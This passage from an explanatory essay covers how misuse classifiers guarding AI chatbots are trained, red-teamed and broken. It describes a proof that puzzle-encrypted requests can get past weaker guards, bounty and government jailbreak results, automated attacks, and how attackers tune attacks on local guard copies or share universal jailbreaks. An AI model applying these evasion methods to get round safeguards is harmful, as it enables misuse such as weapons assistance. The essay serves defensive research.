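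The guarantee does not cover translations, rewordings, additions longer than the limit, or requests that the guard misses in their original wording. Versions that use less computation can lose the guarantee altogether. Kanwat tested a related check that scored segments of a text separately and took the highest score. The check stopped every attack from the families used to train Shieldstral, but missed 23.4% of attacks from held-out families.

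### A proof that some prompts will get past

Even unlimited adversarial training could not produce a perfect guard for every possible model if the guard does much less computing than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing to solve. The puzzle asks for

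$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are prime numbers. "Mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row. The person who chose $p$ and $q$ can first reduce the exponent to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the exponent is 1,024, which the creator reduces to 4. The creator then computes $2^4=16$, while the solver needs ten squarings to reach the same answer. Real puzzles use a much larger $t$ and primes too large to feasibly recover from $n$.

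The construction has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key.
2. A language model normally uses random digits to choose its words. The attacker has one write a harmless-looking prompt, with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of those digits.
3. The protected model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it.
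4. The guard does not have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one by the same writer.

The proof assumes that nobody can solve such puzzles much faster, even with many computers working in parallel. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the message and that the guard has no access to the model's internal workings. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a similar proof covers guards with far more computing power.

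The theorem is a worst-case result. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some attacker and some model exist that defeat every guard that runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues build that model specifically to decode the hidden messages, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They do not prove that any existing chatbot behaves this way, or estimate how many real attacks a guard will miss. A guard could stop 99.9% of the attacks people send without contradicting the theorem.

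Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had considered a theoretical edge case until 2016, when thieves used it to steal over $60 million. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a guard alone, but it does not show that training one is pointless.

### Ways to narrow the gap

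Developers can make a guard's task easier by narrowing its policy, enlarging the guard or giving it more information about the protected model.

A narrow policy helps because some kinds of harm are easier to recognise than others. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on response filters, but it concerns responses whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that building a response filter is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Anthropic's classifiers mainly cover weapons capable of mass casualties, which is more manageable than guarding against every kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes training them on synthetic examples based on written rules for what to allow and block. However, a narrow policy does not make a disguised prompt easier to decode.

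Larger guards are a less certain remedy, since size alone did not reliably improve robustness in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam and harmful answers, then attacked them with added suffixes. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

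Size helped classifiers more when Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. Larger classifiers needed fewer example attacks to learn and often coped better with a new kind of attack, although each round of training took more computing. But at every size, when the defender doubled the computing spent on adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to maintain the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that it might eventually reverse, though it had not for any classifier in the study.

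A guard can address the ability gap more directly by reading the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the model has already decoded a disguised request, the guard may not have to decode it again. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. Running it takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. On fixed jailbreaks, the probe did about as well as a small separate guard, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

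This approach is consistent with the theorem, which applies to guards without such access, but the approach does not guarantee robustness. LADE, which also reads a chat model's activations, missed about half of the attacks designed to evade it.

A company can also reserve its larger guard for suspicious conversations. In one of Anthropic's systems, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Together with other efficiency improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with using one large classifier for everything, and testers found high-risk attacks at about the same rate. But an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger one.

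No participant in the paid testing programme found an attack that got this two-stage system to answer all eight weapons questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

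## Can red-teaming at company scale make a classifier hold?

Red-teaming at company scale has made some classifiers much harder to beat, but testers with enough time and access still get past them. The strongest evidence for adversarial training comes from Anthropic, which trains guards on a narrow policy (mainly weapons capable of mass casualties), pays people to attack them, and can retrain them on what it finds in its own traffic. On the best-protected topics, finding a jailbreak now takes experts hours instead of minutes. The delay helps if the company notices the attacker in time, but much less once someone has shared a working jailbreak.

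### From written rules to training data

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. A jailbreak that works on one question in five would be little help to someone without scientific training who wanted to build a weapon, because they would need help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

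*Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company built its first guards against such attacks:

1. The team wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions covering the list, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals.
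3. The team translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, often combining several changes.
4. A language model received descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote new ones, including attacks spread over several messages.
5. The team fine-tuned one classifier for prompts and one for responses on all this material, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

Most of these steps resemble the way WildGuard's developers made their data. The written list also lets the team respond to a new danger by editing the rules and regenerating the data. The list of allowed content supplies harmless examples on the same topics, which the team found essential for keeping refusals down.

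### Cutting off an answer partway

The classifier for responses has to work while the chatbot is still writing. After every token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In training, the team compared each estimate with the label of the complete answer. If $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score after token $t$ and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, the estimate used in training is

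$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. If the probabilities after the first three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the estimate at the third token is 0.2 early in training and 0.7 late. The later version matches real use, since software that stops an answer at 0.7 can't reverse that decision one token later. Starting with the simpler version makes training more stable, because every token then contributes to training.

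This method has a weakness when two answers begin with the same harmless sentence and only one of them turns harmful. Training on the complete answers' labels pushes the classifier towards 0.5 on that opening, although the opening itself is fine. For the probe in the 2026 system, which reads the protected model's activations, Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each token's loss:

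$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar{z}_k}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the average score over the last 16 tokens. If three of these averages are −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily penalized for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

### What 405 invited attackers found

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, it invited 405 of 800 applicants to look for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. For most of the programme, they could also try again after learning which of their answers had counted. To succeed fully, they had to submit answers to ten questions that were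 at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

None of the 113 reports did so. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions. The headline figure of over 3,000 hours of attacks is the low end of an estimated range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Many of the best reports exploited the automated grader more than the guard, for instance with very long answers that matched many of the points it checked for.

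The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The team then built two versions that refused far less, but the 183 attackers never tested them, so *Constitutional Classifiers* offers strong evidence of robustness only for the prototype.

| System | Topics blocked | Refusals on real traffic | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% in total | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people |
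| Improved version | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% false positives | A sample of prompts written against the prototype |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without guards | 5,681 fixed jailbreak attempts |

The best-known results belong to the last row. Without classifiers, 86% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded, and with them, less than 5% did. The attempts used disguises that the team had kept out of the training data, and some were designed to get past classifiers. But the attempts were fixed before the test, so they could not be adapted to the finished guards. The team also used its collection of jailbreak attempts to choose the guards' thresholds, which may have improved the result slightly.

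The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that participants in a 2025 public challenge found one universal jailbreak. An unofficial summary of the challenge puts the prizes at $55,000. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, counts more than 3,700 hours of human attacks on the system, with one complete success. That is a good record against people who were paid to beat the guard, but it also shows that a member of the public could find a universal jailbreak.

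### A much cheaper successor

The 2026 system, Constitutional Classifiers++, mainly reduced the compute needed for this kind of protection. Its final version runs the probe on every conversation and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

The table follows the design through its four stages. High-risk jailbreaks are again those that answer more than five of eight weapons questions.

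| Design | Computing cost of screening (first design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

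Cost fell by a factor of almost 30 from the first design to the last. The gain in robustness is less certain, because if the two designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The red-teaming programmes also differed in their questions, bounties and protected models.

It is also unclear whether each jailbreak became harder to find. The only high-risk jailbreak against the final design took 30 hours to find. Against the first design, participants found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Nobody found one that did so against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

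Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that difference comes from comparing systems with different settings, since their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final rate is still very low, and because it includes correct refusals, at most about 500 conversations in a million are wrongly refused. Scientists probably get more than their share of these wrongful refusals, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

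### Government testers

Anthropic also gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to its classifiers before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses these revealed. It redesigned the system after one discovery because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

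These testers had far more help than an ordinary attacker. They could see the classifiers' scores, practise on unguarded versions of the model, and study documents about known weaknesses. Their success is therefore a poor guide to what a typical customer could do, but a better one to what a well-resourced group might manage, especially with inside information.

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. The time rose "from minutes to several hours", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The comparison covers two models and requests about biological misuse, so it is better evidence of what a company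 can achieve on one topic than of progress across the industry.

The protection depends heavily on the topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a leader of the institute's red team, one model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The speaker attributes such gains to effort and investment, not to more capable models. This fits the case for a narrow policy and suggests that a company would have to repeat much of the work for every new topic it wanted to protect equally well.

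In February 2026, the institute reported an automated attack that succeeded against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using only information about which inputs the guards blocked.

### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Anthropic has since automated its own attacks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, the company compared an automated red-teaming system with the people who had attacked its biological weapons classifiers for bounties between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 pairs, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

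This lets the company find and repair errors much faster than before, but it also weakens the earlier evidence. If a program can find better attacks in two days than paid participants do in months, a bounty programme with few successes does not show that few weaknesses exist. Other people can build automated attackers too, although they may have less access to the classifiers. The roadmap doesn't give absolute success rates, so people outside the company don't know how large the remaining weakness is.

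In its roadmap, Anthropic commits to safeguards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, but declines to guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

By November 2026, Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

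The explanation refers to a rising standard, which does not imply that the classifiers had become worse. A more capable model can give more help to an attacker who jailbreaks it, so a failure rate that was tolerable for one model may be too high for the next. Still, the pause shows that the company with the most extensive published programme of this kind decided its guards were not ready for its newest models.

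### How a beatable classifier can buy time

A classifier that people can beat may still prevent harm if beating it takes long enough for the company to notice. It can also help by making a long project unreliable. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process and otherwise gets partial information. If the process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker has a $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, chance of getting detailed answers for all ten. Real attackers can rephrase a question or look for the answer elsewhere, so the true figure would be higher.

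Developing a jailbreak also sets off flags, which a company can use to spot an attacker if it tracks them across messages instead of judging each message alone. Participants in the bounty programmes could carry on after the classifiers blocked them, but a company can close a customer's account. If developing an attack triggers 10,000 flags and the company closes an account after 20, the attacker would need 500 accounts, and each closure would give the company more examples to learn from. The UK AI Security Institute draws a similar lesson from its automated attack, which was hard to stop in a single exchange but set off many flags during development.

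Anthropic now adds a slower check to the classifiers that block messages. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how software asks Claude to assess the conversation after each response. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

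With a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking but is more acceptable for deciding what to investigate. The test treated the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so it can't reveal misuse that both miss. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped improve the other classifiers.

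Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes regular updates to its classifiers based on how people use its models. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company has blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development. One request sought help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* (Ortutay, 2026). These cases show that the company catches some people, but not how many it misses.

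All of this works only where the safeguards are switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's biological weapons classifiers were off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The first bounty programme had exposed a smaller gap, in which a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. One report had looked like a universal jailbreak until the team discovered the error. More adversarial training would not have prevented either problem.

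### When one person shares a jailbreak

The argument about cost assumes that each attacker has to do the work. A universal jailbreak undermines it, because one person can find the method and everyone else can copy it. If discovery takes $D$ hours, each use takes $u$ hours, and $n$ people use the method, the average effort per person is

$$\frac{D}{n} + u.$$

If a method takes 30 hours to discover and six minutes to use, the average time for each of 1,000 users is about eight minutes. The later users also skip the many failed attempts that might have got them banned. Because the same method works on nearly every question, the chances of success at each step are no longer independent. The ten-step project that succeeded 0.6% of the time may now succeed almost every time.

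Sharing a jailbreak can also hurt attackers, because the company can learn of it at the same time as its new users. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details, and that it has prepared several kinds of rapid response. So a jailbreak posted on a popular forum might work for only a few days.

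A jailbreak that stays within a small group is harder to deal with, because the group can test it sparingly, avoid the forums, and save it for the questions that matter. Earlier users of ordinary jailbreaks kept one family of them off public websites for months. For weapons that could kill many people, one capable group may be enough to cause the harm, even if the classifier stops a thousand casual users.

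A company should measure not only the hours needed for a first break, but also how long a working jailbreak survives afterwards and how many harmful answers it yields before the company closes the gap. A guard that takes 30 hours to break and two days to repair may protect better than one that takes 100 hours to break and six months to repair. Bounty programmes measure the time to a first break well, but they hardly measure how long the jailbreak lasts or how much harm it does.

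### What a deployer of an open guard lacks

Most of these advantages disappear for someone who downloads a guard and puts it in front of a chatbot. The biggest loss is the ability to see attacks while they are being developed. A search like Kanwat's can take hundreds of tries per request, and a company hosting the guard could count those tries and ban the account. An attacker who runs the search on a local copy triggers no flags, so the deployer may not see the attack until it already works.

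The deployer can still log traffic and close accounts, though a small service has few attacks to learn from. Bounties are also harder to afford. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme, not counting the staff needed to judge the reports and retrain the classifiers. When the developer of an open guard repairs a weakness, every deployer has to install the new version. The first Prompt Guard is still being downloaded, which suggests that many deployers will not update.

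Anthropic also leaves some details of its protections out of its public roadmap to keep them secret. This makes attacks harder to plan, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own account of how well the protections work. Anthropic manually vets some users and exempts them from the classifiers, so it can be strict without shutting out every legitimate researcher. A small deployer is less likely to have staff who can check whether someone works in a biology laboratory.

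A deployer can recover part of the advantage by fine-tuning a private copy of the guard, hiding its scores and limiting repeated attempts. The attacker's local copy then differs from the deployed guard, so some attacks developed on it will fail. Others will still work because the two guards share most of their training. The deployer would see some of the failed attempts and could log them and ban the accounts responsible.
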